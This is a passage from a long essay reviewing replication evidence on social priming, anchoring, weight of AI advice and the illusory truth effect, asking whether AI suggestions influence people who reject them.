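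The preregistered studies in the same data averaged 0.02. Dai and colleagues reply that this figure comes from only 13 effects, most of them from replications, and that people who repeat a study also make choices that can produce a null result. They are right that 13 effects is a small number, since the margin of error, from −0.20 to 0.24, includes effects large enough to be useful. Schwarz and Strack, whom Weingarten and colleagues quote, argue that a replication can copy a procedure exactly and still fail to recreate the original psychological conditions. This can happen if, for example, Belgian students don't associate Florida with pensioners, which is why Doyen and colleagues first asked 80 people which words they connected with old age.

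I doubt that any of this shows that the effect is real, partly because the corrections depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about selection. A different method, which assumes strong selection for results in the predicted direction, reduces the average effect from 0.37 to 0.03. Such methods mostly model which results get published. They can't fully correct for earlier choices that make a result look clean, such as dropping a few participants or trying a second outcome. Mac Giolla and colleagues make a similar argument for trusting replications more than corrected averages.

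The true effects also vary widely. From the variances that Dai and colleagues report, they have an SD of about 0.4 around a mean of 0.37. A new priming experiment could therefore have a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.15, and in almost a fifth of cases the effect would run in the wrong direction. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticizes the meta-analysis for leaving out this range, and notes that 84% of the effects came from primes that people could plainly see. Some of those people may have noticed the cue and acted on it. The positive average could thus include some real effects of cues that people noticed, even if the claim about unconscious influence is false.

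Few psychologists still run social priming experiments, so the latest evidence, from 2026, is arguments over old data. In Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, Brian Nosek, who has led large replication projects, said he couldn't name a single replicable finding in the field.

### How small studies fill a literature with false findings

A field can reach this state without anyone faking data. Suppose that psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. If power is 0.3, they detect 30 of the 100 true effects. With a significance threshold of 0.05, they also get a positive result for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Only 30 of the 75 significant findings are true. In general,

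share of significant findings that are true = (power × prior odds) / (power × prior odds + significance threshold).

With the numbers above, this gives

(0.3 × 1/9) / (0.3 × 1/9 + 0.05) = 0.033 / 0.083 = 0.4.

If journals publish only the significant results, readers see 75 successes and none of the 925 failures. Every published study appears to confirm its hypothesis, even though most of the hypotheses are false.

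Flexible analysis makes this worse. Suppose each team measures four independent outcomes and reports whichever one is statistically significant, and that a real effect changes only one of them. Running four tests raises the false-positive rate to about 19%. Teams then find about 40 of the 100 real effects but also about 167 false ones, so the share of findings that are real falls from 40% to about 19%.

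Small samples also exaggerate real effects. With 15 people in each group, as in the walking experiment, a difference must reach about 0.75 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it almost fourfold or more. The original studies in the review by Mac Giolla and colleagues had 63 participants on average, so a significant difference had to be at least about 0.5 SD. Their average effect was 0.72 SD. That average is weak evidence of a powerful phenomenon, because a much smaller effect in studies of this size would not have been significant and would probably not have been published.

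The prior odds matter as much as power, and nobody can measure them directly. At even odds and a power of 0.3, 86% of significant findings would be true. Social priming probably had prior odds worse than 1 to 9 or very flexible analyses. If 40% of its findings had been true, around 20 of the 52 independent replications would have tested a real effect, and at least a few should have detected it.

Among people who accept no AI suggestions, the 2023 co-writing experiment would have had a power of about 0.5 to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. A significant result would have a 53% probability of being true if the prior odds of a real effect were 1 to 9, and 91% if they were even. I think the odds are better than 1 to 9, because reading an argument sometimes persuades people, whereas nobody had much reason to expect that reading the word "bingo" would slow anyone down. Readers who assume different odds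 could reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same result.

A good replication narrows that disagreement quickly. If a finding has a 40% chance of being true and a study with a power of 0.9 replicates it, the chance rises to about 92%. If the study fails to replicate it, the chance drops to about 7%.

### Why "doctor" still primes "nurse"

One form of priming, *semantic priming*, has replicated very well. In these experiments, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They recognize "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "airplane", in an example from *On the psychology of environmental preferences*. The usual explanation is that related concepts are linked in memory, so activating one partly activates the others.

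There is even evidence for this effect with primes that appear too briefly for people to notice. A 2009 meta-analysis that Dai and colleagues summarize found an average of 0.80 over 88 such effects, and effect size had no significant relation to sample size. (Critics doubt that participants in such studies were always unaware of the primes. The effect of words that people can plainly see doesn't depend on this.)

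Social priming starts from the same idea but adds the claim that bringing a concept to mind also changes behavior. Reading about old age presumably does make the word "grey" easier to recognize, but the finding that it makes people walk more slowly failed to replicate. An AI suggestion could likewise bring a topic to mind without changing anyone's opinion.

Semantic priming studies also have a much stronger design, because researchers compare each person with themselves over many words. Suppose related words speed up everyone's answers by 30 milliseconds. People's average speeds differ with an SD of 100 milliseconds, and a single answer varies around a person's own average with an SD of 150. If two groups of 15 people each give one answer per person, the standard error of the difference is about 66 milliseconds, more than twice the effect. Now suppose the same 30 people each answer 100 times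 after related words and 100 times after unrelated ones. Differences in people's average speeds cancel out, and with so many answers the standard error drops to about 4 milliseconds. The second study would almost certainly detect the effect, while the first would almost certainly miss it.

A study that records one walk down a corridor gets one measurement per person, and so does a study that surveys people after they write an essay. Researchers can't easily ask someone to form an opinion on standardized testing 200 times.

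### Five criteria, and the cases that break them

These successes and failures suggest five things to check before trusting an effect of mere exposure:

1. The cue bears on the judgement that people are asked to make.
2. Little time passes between the cue and the judgement.
3. The effect appears within persons, when researchers compare the same people with and without the cue.
4. Independent teams find it.
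5. Larger samples do not shrink it.

A reader can check the first three marks from a description of the experiment. The last two require a track record, which a new effect doesn't have. The fourth remains open for the two studies of slanted assistants because they share authors.

| Effect | Cue bears on judgement | Little delay | Within persons | Independent teams find it | Large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
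| Related word → recognizing a word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Effect holds |
| Source of a quotation → agreeing with it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Effect holds |
| Hostile phrases → judging a stranger hostile | Partly | Yes | No | No | Close to zero |
| Flag → political views | No | Yes | No | No | No effect |
| Imagined professor → trivia score | No | Yes | No | No | No effect |

The hostile phrases are the hardest case for the first criterion. In a classic 1979 experiment, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then judge a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. The cue and the judgement both concerned hostility, and little time passed between them. An earlier meta-analysis of this kind of priming had found an effect of 0.35. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found a very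 slight effect in the predicted direction on one measure and a slight effect in the opposite direction on the other. *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect* (2021) tested 2,123 people in a close replication and 2,579 in a modified version, and found effects of 0.09 and 0.05, neither of them significant. These effects could be real, since the margins of error reach 0.22 and 0.15, but they would be much smaller than the earlier estimate of 0.35.

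A cue must therefore do more than share a concept with the judgement. A sentence about someone breaking a leg gives no information about whether this particular man is hostile, whereas Washington's name is a reason (perhaps a poor one) to think well of a quotation. A stricter version of the first criterion would require the cue to give people something they could use as information in answering the question. The claim that tests hold every applicant to the same standard clearly meets that requirement, but a suggestion that merely mentions schools does not. However, I adjusted the criterion after seeing a failure, as priming researchers did with their moderators, so the stricter version still has to hold up on cases I didn't use to devise it.

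Even a cue that bears closely on the attitude it is meant to change may have little effect. In the Many Labs project, the effect with weak support was that of imagining contact with a member of another ethnic group, which should reduce prejudice against that group.

The second criterion doesn't distinguish between the effects in the table, because all five had little delay. Participants began the trivia test straight after writing about professors, and the effect still failed to replicate. A short delay is probably necessary for effects that depend on a concept being briefly active in memory, but it need not matter when the cue teaches people something. Someone who learns from a suggestion that a university has brought back its entrance test may remember this for weeks, whether or not they accepted the suggestion.

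An effect also doesn't have to be shown within persons to replicate. The quotation experiment and most of the other successful replications in the Many Labs project compared different people, and large samples made up for the noise. Comparing people with themselves can also create a problem, since participants who see both versions may guess what the researchers want. The review by Mac Giolla and colleagues left out within-person studies, mostly for lack of the necessary statistics, so we can't tell from it whether social priming would have done better in that form.

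Independent replication is the most convincing of the five, but it doesn't establish what caused the effect. Doyen and colleagues, an independent team, used sensors to confirm that people walked more slowly when the experimenters expected them to. If every laboratory shares the same flaw, an effect can replicate everywhere and still have little to do with the cue. In studies of a slanted writing assistant, that flaw might be that participants work out which side the researchers expect them to take and answer accordingly.

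Estimates of real effects also shrink in larger samples, because the first published estimate is usually too high. In 66 of the 70 pairs that Mac Giolla and colleagues compared, the replication found a smaller effect than the original. An effect survives if its estimate levels off well above zero as samples grow, for example by falling from 0.5 to 0.2 and staying there. In independent replications of social priming, the estimate fell to 0.002.

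## Does a rejected number or verdict still pull judgement?

Anchoring, in which considering a number shifts people's own estimates toward it, held up in large replications where social priming failed. It is the best reason to expect that an AI's answer influences people who don't adopt it. Anchors are often numbers that people have little or no reason to believe, much like an AI estimate that someone has rejected. However, the effect seems to depend on people thinking about the number. Most studies of AI advice also report averages that include people who adopted the AI's answer, which makes it hard to tell how much the answer influenced those who rejected it.

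### Compare, then estimate

The standard procedure comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. People who got a 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people who got a 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

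Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made such effects comparable across questions. They first asked a calibration group to estimate each quantity without an anchor, and then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. Their anchoring index is

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

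An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors themselves. For the wheel of fortune, the index is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36.

The anchoring index can be much higher. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* gives the example of Jacowitz and Kahneman's question about the length of the Mississippi. People gave a median estimate of 300 miles after comparing the length with 70 miles, and 1,500 miles after comparing it with 2,000 miles, which is an index of 0.62.

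Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues found effects of more than 1 SD on all four anchoring questions. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 SD, with a margin of error from 0.765 to 0.884. The average remains large after corrections for selective publication, unlike the average for priming. Anchors also work when people spend their own money. *Anchoring in Payment* covers 16 field studies with 21,997 customers who could pay what they wanted, and the suggested amounts influenced what they paid.

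But 0.825 SD is a poor forecast for any particular setting, because about 94% of the variation between the pooled results reflects real differences rather than chance. In the meta-analysis, effects tended to be smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it was on a different dimension from the answer, or when people saw it but did not have to compare it with anything. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which the size of the effect again varied with people's knowledge of the topic and with whether the anchor was on the same dimension as the answer.

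### Numbers that are merely present

In the standard procedure, researchers have people compare the anchor with the answer. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested what happens when nobody asks for that comparison. In one experiment, the researchers told most of the 549 students to copy an "ID number" of about 1,930 onto a questionnaire. Some then checked only whether the number was in red or blue ink. Others checked whether it was above a nearby number such as 1,920, and others whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of physicians.

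The more attention the task required, the more the ID number raised the estimates. Wilson and colleagues report correlations equivalent to about 0.3 SD for students who checked the ink, 0.6 for those who compared the ID with a nearby number, and 1.1 for those who compared it with the number of physicians. Of the students who had an ID number, 79% said it had no effect on their answer. Yet those students estimated 322 physicians on average, while students without an ID number estimated 221. People who deny that a suggestion influenced them may therefore be wrong.

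Wilson and colleagues also found that an irrelevant number did not influence students who said they knew a lot about the United Nations when they estimated how many members it had. In a study of cancer estimates, copying 35 numbers, each around 4,500, raised people's answers, but copying seven such numbers did not. The cancer result is fragile because it comes from 110 students in five groups and was only just significant. After the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who knew a lot about the topic, and they acknowledge that including them would have weakened some of the effects.

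Later attempts to show that merely seeing a number sways judgement mostly failed. Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman called the effect "fragile" in the title of their 2002 follow-up. But Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, went further than Wilson and colleagues and reported that numbers in the surroundings could influence people even when they weren't asked to do anything with them. In their study, people were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

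The second Many Labs project repeated one of their studies, on sales estimates. The original effect was 0.30 SD. The replication found 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.09, according to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three studies with the same basic method and found a robust effect of standard anchors but no significant effect of incidental numbers. They conclude that anchoring requires explicit thinking about the anchor. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a critical review on the Replication Index blog, reached the same conclusion before its author had heard of their work.

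*Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, by Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, reports two failed attempts to replicate an experiment in which numbers shown too briefly to notice influenced people's price estimates. Both attempts were preregistered and had large samples.

### Which of these is an ignored suggestion?

The effect of a rejected number or verdict depends on whether the user read it and compared it with her own view. An AI estimate that she never reads should have next to no effect. If she reads it, compares it with her own view and decides that it is too high, she has done what participants do in standard anchoring experiments, so it would not be surprising if the AI's number still pulled her estimate towards it. Software that makes people accept or reject each answer encourages this comparison, while autocomplete does not.

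Users often read an AI's figure and carry on without deciding whether to accept it. The closest precedent is probably an experiment by Northcraft and Neale, which Wilson and colleagues describe. Real estate agents estimated a house's value from a packet of information that included its listing price. The researchers varied this price and didn't ask the agents to compare it with anything, but agents who saw a lower price gave lower valuations.

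Wilson and colleagues do not find this surprising, because sellers usually set prices with some idea of what the house is worth, so the agents had a reason to use the number. An AI's estimate is also about the quantity in question and is often informative, which makes it more likely to influence people than a restaurant's name. The influence is also easier to explain, because an agent who takes the listing price into account has learned something from it, and the same may be true of a doctor who moves a little towards an AI's figure.

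### What happens when people know the answer is wrong?

A stricter test is to show users an answer they know to be wrong. Psychologists have several explanations of anchoring, which predict different results for this test.

- *Insufficient adjustment:* People start at the anchor, move away from it in steps, and stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Since plausible values form a range, they stop at the near edge of it.
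- *Selective recall* (psychologists call it selective accessibility): When people ask themselves whether the anchor could be right, they think of facts that fit it. Those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate.
- *Reasonable use of information:* People move towards the number because they think it tells them something.

Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue sample and would estimate that 40% of its cells are tumour cells, though anything from 30% to 50% seems plausible to her. An AI's estimate is 80%. She sees that it counted immune cells as tumour cells, so she rejects its estimate.

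| Explanation | What she does | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Starts at 80% and goes down until the figure is plausible | About 50% |
| Selective recall | Considers whether 80% could be right and notices the densest patches of tumour | Above 40%, or 40% if she dismissed the answer at once |
| Reasonable use of information | Disregards an answer that she knows comes from a mistake | 40% |

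None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. Reasonable use of information can't easily explain the wheel-of-fortune result, because a random number carries no information about Africa. But random numbers had smaller effects in the meta-analysis, which suggests that reasonable use of information accounts for part of the effect in other studies. If people were using the anchor reasonably, those who know about the bias should also give it less weight, but Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, found no evidence of this in three replications with 653 participants. Warnings also failed in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. However, a general warning about anchors is much less informative than seeing exactly what the AI got wrong.

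*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants, which did not find that people with more time get further from an anchor. The theory that people adjust in steps predicts that they should. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. High anchors made the estimates about 1,570 km longer than low anchors did, and a time limit didn't significantly strengthen the effect. The team recommends discarding the current version of the theory.

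The evidence that time pressure does not strengthen anchoring is weaker than four failures would suggest. In the river study, people with the time limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more rushed. Two of the other studies used unusual response formats and found inconsistent anchoring or none, so time pressure had little to strengthen.

The same team regards selective recall as falsified because other researchers' tests failed to support it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, citing people's eye movements during estimation tasks. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether an answer still influences people's estimates when they know it is wrong. The most direct test would be to show people an AI's answer, make sure they know why it is wrong, and compare their estimates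 with those of people who never saw it.

### Weight of advice

Researchers who study AI advice usually do something else. They ask for a first estimate, show the AI's answer, and ask for a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the AI's answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's answer − first estimate).

If the pathologist first says 40%, sees the AI's 80% and ends at 50%, her weight of advice is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she kept her first estimate, 1 if she adopted the AI's, and negative if she moved away from it.

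An average weight of advice doesn't show how many people accepted the advice. If ten people average 0.4, four of them may have adopted the AI's answer while the other six didn't move at all, so the AI had no influence on anyone who rejected its answer. Or all ten may have moved 40% of the way toward it, in which case the AI influenced everyone even though nobody adopted its answer.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, reports a mean weight on the advice of 0.41 for the whole sample. That includes 77 investors who did not revise their choice and so had a weight of exactly zero. The others had a mean of 0.51. The two means imply that about one investor in five ignored the advice. The 0.51 still combines people who adopted the recommendation with people who moved part of the way.

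Partial movement toward the AI's estimate counts as exposure-only influence here, but it is also ambiguous, because two different processes can produce the same final estimate. A person may average her own estimate and the AI's on purpose, which is often sensible and amounts to partly accepting the advice. Or she may be anchored in the stricter sense, where the number pulls her estimate even though she has decided not to use it.

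The people who rejected the advice completely had already written down an estimate, which was easy to leave unchanged. In many real tools, the AI's answer appears before the user has formed a view, so the user has no first estimate to return to. The 77 investors who gave the advice zero weight might still have been influenced if the recommendation had come first.

Many researchers set negative weights to zero before averaging, which can make rejected advice appear to have influence when it had none on average. If one person who rejects the advice moves 20% of the way towards it (a weight of 0.2) and another moves 20% away, their average weight is zero, but setting the negative weight to zero raises it to 0.1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, shows how much estimates can vary with the method. With weights limited to between 0 and 1, and cases where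 the AI nearly agreed with the person left out, the average weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.41, close to the 0.44 for a human expert. A regression on the forecasts gave the same AI a weight of 0.55, though with a wide margin of error (0.36 to 0.70).

### Pathologists and a fallible AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of anchoring on AI advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on screen. The predictions came from a real AI, which made substantial errors on about half of the images.

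Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to predict each expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's answer. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's answer had a weight of 0.44. The AI's answer still had a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. The researchers take this as evidence that experts could not fully disregard bad suggestions, even when they probably recognized them as unreliable.

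The study did not analyse rejected advice separately. The 0.30 is an average over experts who adopted a bad answer and experts who refused it, so it does not isolate the effect of rejected advice. Some experts certainly adopted the bad answer. Laboratories need about 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, and in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had first been on the correct side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, experts followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. An analysis of rejected verdicts would measure how far the percentages moved among experts who disagreed with the AI about the threshold and stayed on their own side.

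The regression can also give the AI's answer a positive weight even if the expert never saw it. An expert's two estimates of an image differ by chance, so if the first was too low, the second will probably be higher. The AI's answer helps to predict this change because it also contains information about the true percentage. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the weight arises this way.

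Suppose the true percentages vary between images with an SD of 25 points, and the AI's answer and each of the expert's estimates have independent errors with an SD of 15. Even if the AI had no influence, the regression would give it a weight of about 0.42. That figure is too high, because experts tend to misjudge the same image in the same way twice. If half of the variance in their errors carries over to the second round, the false weight drops to about 0.21. For the cases where the AI was worse than the expert, the false weight would be about 0.16 even with fully independent errors, roughly half of the 0.30 that Rosbach and colleagues found. Some of the pull on these experts was probably real, but how much of it affected people who rejected the advice is unknown.

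Their other measure has a similar flaw. It ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who starts at 40%, sees an AI answer of 60% and moves down to 35% scores 0.17, as if she had moved slightly towards the AI's answer. The average score of 0.51 therefore includes some ordinary wavering.

### Verdicts, and the choice not to answer

People can't move partway towards a verdict, but they can report how sure they are. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each looked at 160 faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict. They moved furthest when it contradicted a firm belief and barely moved when it confirmed one.

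Someone who raises her estimate of the chance that a person is over 21 from 10% to 30% after the AI says "Over 21" still thinks the person is under 21, so she has rejected the verdict but it has changed her belief. The pattern suggests that this happened often, but the averages combine such people with those who changed sides. It is also reasonable to become less certain when a fairly accurate source disagrees. If the AI's verdict is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, a person who starts at 10% should go to 25%, and one who starts at 50% should go to 75%. Oddly, the participants did the reverse, moving less from the middle than from an extreme that the AI contradicted. They may have realized that their extreme answers were overconfident. Every participant received the AI's verdicts, so we can't tell how much people would have revised without them.

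*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a result that sounds even more like influence from rejected advice, but could have another explanation. In the study, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, although they judged its advice less correct. They also had more room to move, since someone who starts with the exact reverse of the AI's ranking can't change anything without getting closer to it. Discussing the stocks with the AI also involves much more than seeing a suggestion.

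An AI's answer can also affect whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the most relevant experiment, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically. People said "I don't know" 35% of the time without that answer and 1% of the time with it. When wrong answers cost money, the figures were 39% and 7%. The effect is huge for this field, and Marcoccia and colleagues found it in all five of their experiments.

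A person who dismisses the AI's answer but then guesses instead of admitting ignorance has been influenced by exposure alone. But most of the effect probably comes from people accepting the AI's answer. In the preceding experiment, where people could ask for the AI's answer, 28% of answers were correct without the AI and 11% with it. That drop is hard to explain unless many people gave the AI's wrong answer. The published rates don't separate people who followed the displayed answer from people who did not.

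With the AI's answer on screen and no money at stake, 7% of responses were correct and 1% were "I don't know". If the displayed answers were all wrong, the people who answered correctly must have rejected them. By this rough calculation, at most about one in eight of the responses that departed from the AI's answer was "I don't know", compared with one in three when there was no AI. This large difference could come from selection rather than from an effect on people who rejected the AI's answer. People who knew the colour of the uniform had the best reason to reject the AI's answer, and they would never have said "I don't know" in the first place. The same selection problem arises with writers who accept no suggestions.

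### From estimates to opinions

A number that shifts people's estimates may not change their decisions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on doctors' and patients' estimates of risk, but they chose similar treatments whether the number was high or low. Doctors who had to account for their judgements gave estimates that were no less affected.

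Writing an opinion about standardized testing is even less like the tasks in which anchoring is reliable. A suggested sentence in grey text gives the writer no number to start from, and nobody asks her to compare it with her own position. She also probably has a view already, much as Wilson's more knowledgeable students had their own answers. The evidence on anchoring makes it quite likely that a doctor who reads and rejects an AI's estimate will still lean slightly towards it, but it gives much less reason to expect a writer's opinion to shift because of a suggestion she typed past.

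## Does seeing a claim again make it seem truer or more likeable?

A writer who does not accept a suggestion may see its claim again later, in a newspaper or a survey question, and find it familiar. That familiarity can make the claim seem truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. The effect has replicated well for statements of fact, even after a single earlier reading. There is much less evidence that repetition changes opinions about a policy. The mere-exposure effect, in which repetition makes things more likeable, explains little of the influence that writing assistants seem to have.

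### Sixty statements, three sessions

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977. College students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Some were repeated in later sessions, while others appeared only once. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that students rated the repeated statements as truer with each session, whether or not they were true.

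Most later experiments use a single repetition. People read a list of statements, often rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a longer list that mixes these statements with new ones. Researchers usually vary which statements are repeated across participants, so that the repeated ones aren't more believable to begin with.

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 such studies. The average effect was 0.39 SD when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average of 0.37 after correcting for selective publication, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.44.

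These averages alone are not very reassuring, because Dai and colleagues also found an average of 0.37 for behavioural priming. The true effects also vary about as widely as those for priming, with an SD of roughly 0.45 based on the variances Ye and colleagues report. An earlier review found that a suspiciously high 96% of illusory truth studies reported significant results.

Unlike priming, illusory truth still appears when independent teams fix their plans in advance. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) was a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data. Across the 567 people analysed, repeated statements got an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026), another Registered Report, tested 296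 people. Repetition raised their ratings of false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 on a six-point scale.

Bowes and Fazio give the size of that effect as 0.26, because they divide by how much the change varies from person to person. Dividing by the spread of people's ratings, as for the co-writing experiments, gives about 0.16. The effect is real, but in some careful studies it is small.

### Ease as a sign of truth

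Most psychologists explain the effect by *fluency*, the ease with which a person processes something. The explanation has five steps:

1. Reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, such as lithium, metals and lightness.
2. These links make the statement easier to take in the next time.
3. The reader notices the ease but doesn't put it down to the earlier reading.
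4. She has learned from experience that statements which are easy to process are more often true, partly because people repeat the one true account of something more often than any particular false one.
5. She therefore takes the ease as a sign of truth.

Experiments without repetition provide evidence for this. Hassan and Barber cite findings that people rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. The effect can reverse when people learn to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that ease is only a cue that people can learn to interpret differently.

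Repetition may also have an effect only when people can compare easier statements with harder ones, which someone who sees only familiar claims cannot do. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who rated both repeated and new statements. Ye and colleagues found only five effects from studies in which one group rated repeated statements and another rated new ones. These averaged 0.17, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in that design. The co-writing experiments also compare different groups of people.

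It can be reasonable to believe a repeated claim more. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that doing so makes beliefs more accurate when a source is generally credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, and a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. After the source makes the claim once, she should think it 80% likely. If the source checks again and independently reaches the same answer, the odds that the claim is true rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. But if the source just repeats itself, she should stay at 80%. An assistant with a hidden instruction to favour standardized testing repeats its arguments because of that instruction, so the repetition is no further evidence that they are true.

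### More repetitions, less plausible claims

Hassan and Barber varied how often people read trivia statements and asked for truth ratings a week later, on a scale from 1 to 6. In one experiment, new statements averaged 3.64, statements people had read once averaged 4.26, and statements they had read 27 times averaged 4.87. A single reading therefore produced half of the total increase. The researchers describe the relationship as logarithmic:

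truth rating = *a* + *b* × log(1 + number of earlier readings).

On such a curve, each further reading adds less than the one before. The first reading raised ratings by 0.62 points, more than the increase of about 0.26 points predicted by a logarithmic curve drawn through the ratings for 0 and 27 readings. The samples were small, though, with 51 and 57 people in the two experiments, and roughly a third of the people who signed up were included in the analysis.

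Repetition can also reduce trust if it looks like persuasion. In a study by Koch and Zerback, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made people suspect that he was trying to persuade them and trust him less. An assistant that makes the same point at every pause could easily raise the same suspicion.

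The evidence is mixed on whether repetition makes implausible claims more believable. Hassan and Barber cite "The earth is a perfect square" as a statement that repetition made more believable, while Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, cite it as one too implausible for repetition to have that effect. Bowes and Fazio offer a plausible explanation for such disagreements: when almost everyone gives a statement the lowest rating, there is little variation for repetition to affect.

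Bowes and Fazio tested this idea on conspiracy theories. An earlier study had found that repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories, but its participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible. When Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility, the gap narrowed, with effects of 0.15 points for trivia and 0.08 for conspiracy theories. The remaining difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061), but this does not show that the two effects are equal.

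Repetition can make people more inclined to believe a claim even when it contradicts what they know. In one experiment, the claim was that the leopard is the fastest land animal. But people seem to rely on repetition most when they have little knowledge to draw on. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026) used statements chosen to be hard to judge, such as "Women get hiccups more often than men". Among its 165 participants, the odds of calling a statement true were nearly seven times as high if it was a repeat. Showing the statements as Instagram-style posts with like counts did not reduce the effect.

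### What people do at the first encounter

A writer reads a suggestion in order to decide whether to use it. This could matter a great deal, because the size of the effect depends on what people do when they first see a statement. Ye and colleagues report these averages:

| First encounter | Average effect (SD) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People just read or listen | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
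| They do another task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| They judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| They get a cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

The averages come from studies that also differed in other ways. However, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern in two experiments with nearly identical procedures. People saw 60 statements about invented brands and later rated these and 60 new ones. The effect was clear among the 527 people who had only read the statements the first time, but not significant among the 519 who had judged whether they were true. Perhaps people who had judged the statements remembered some of their verdicts and had less need to rely on how easy a statement was to process. The protection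 may be temporary, since the effect came back after a week in earlier work.

Bell and colleagues also labelled some statements as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. Among people who had only read the statements, the labels made no significant difference to how true they seemed later. In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements may be false also made no clear difference, much like the warnings about biased autocomplete. The effect apparently reverses only when people learn that a particular statement is false and remember that it is.

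### From facts to opinions

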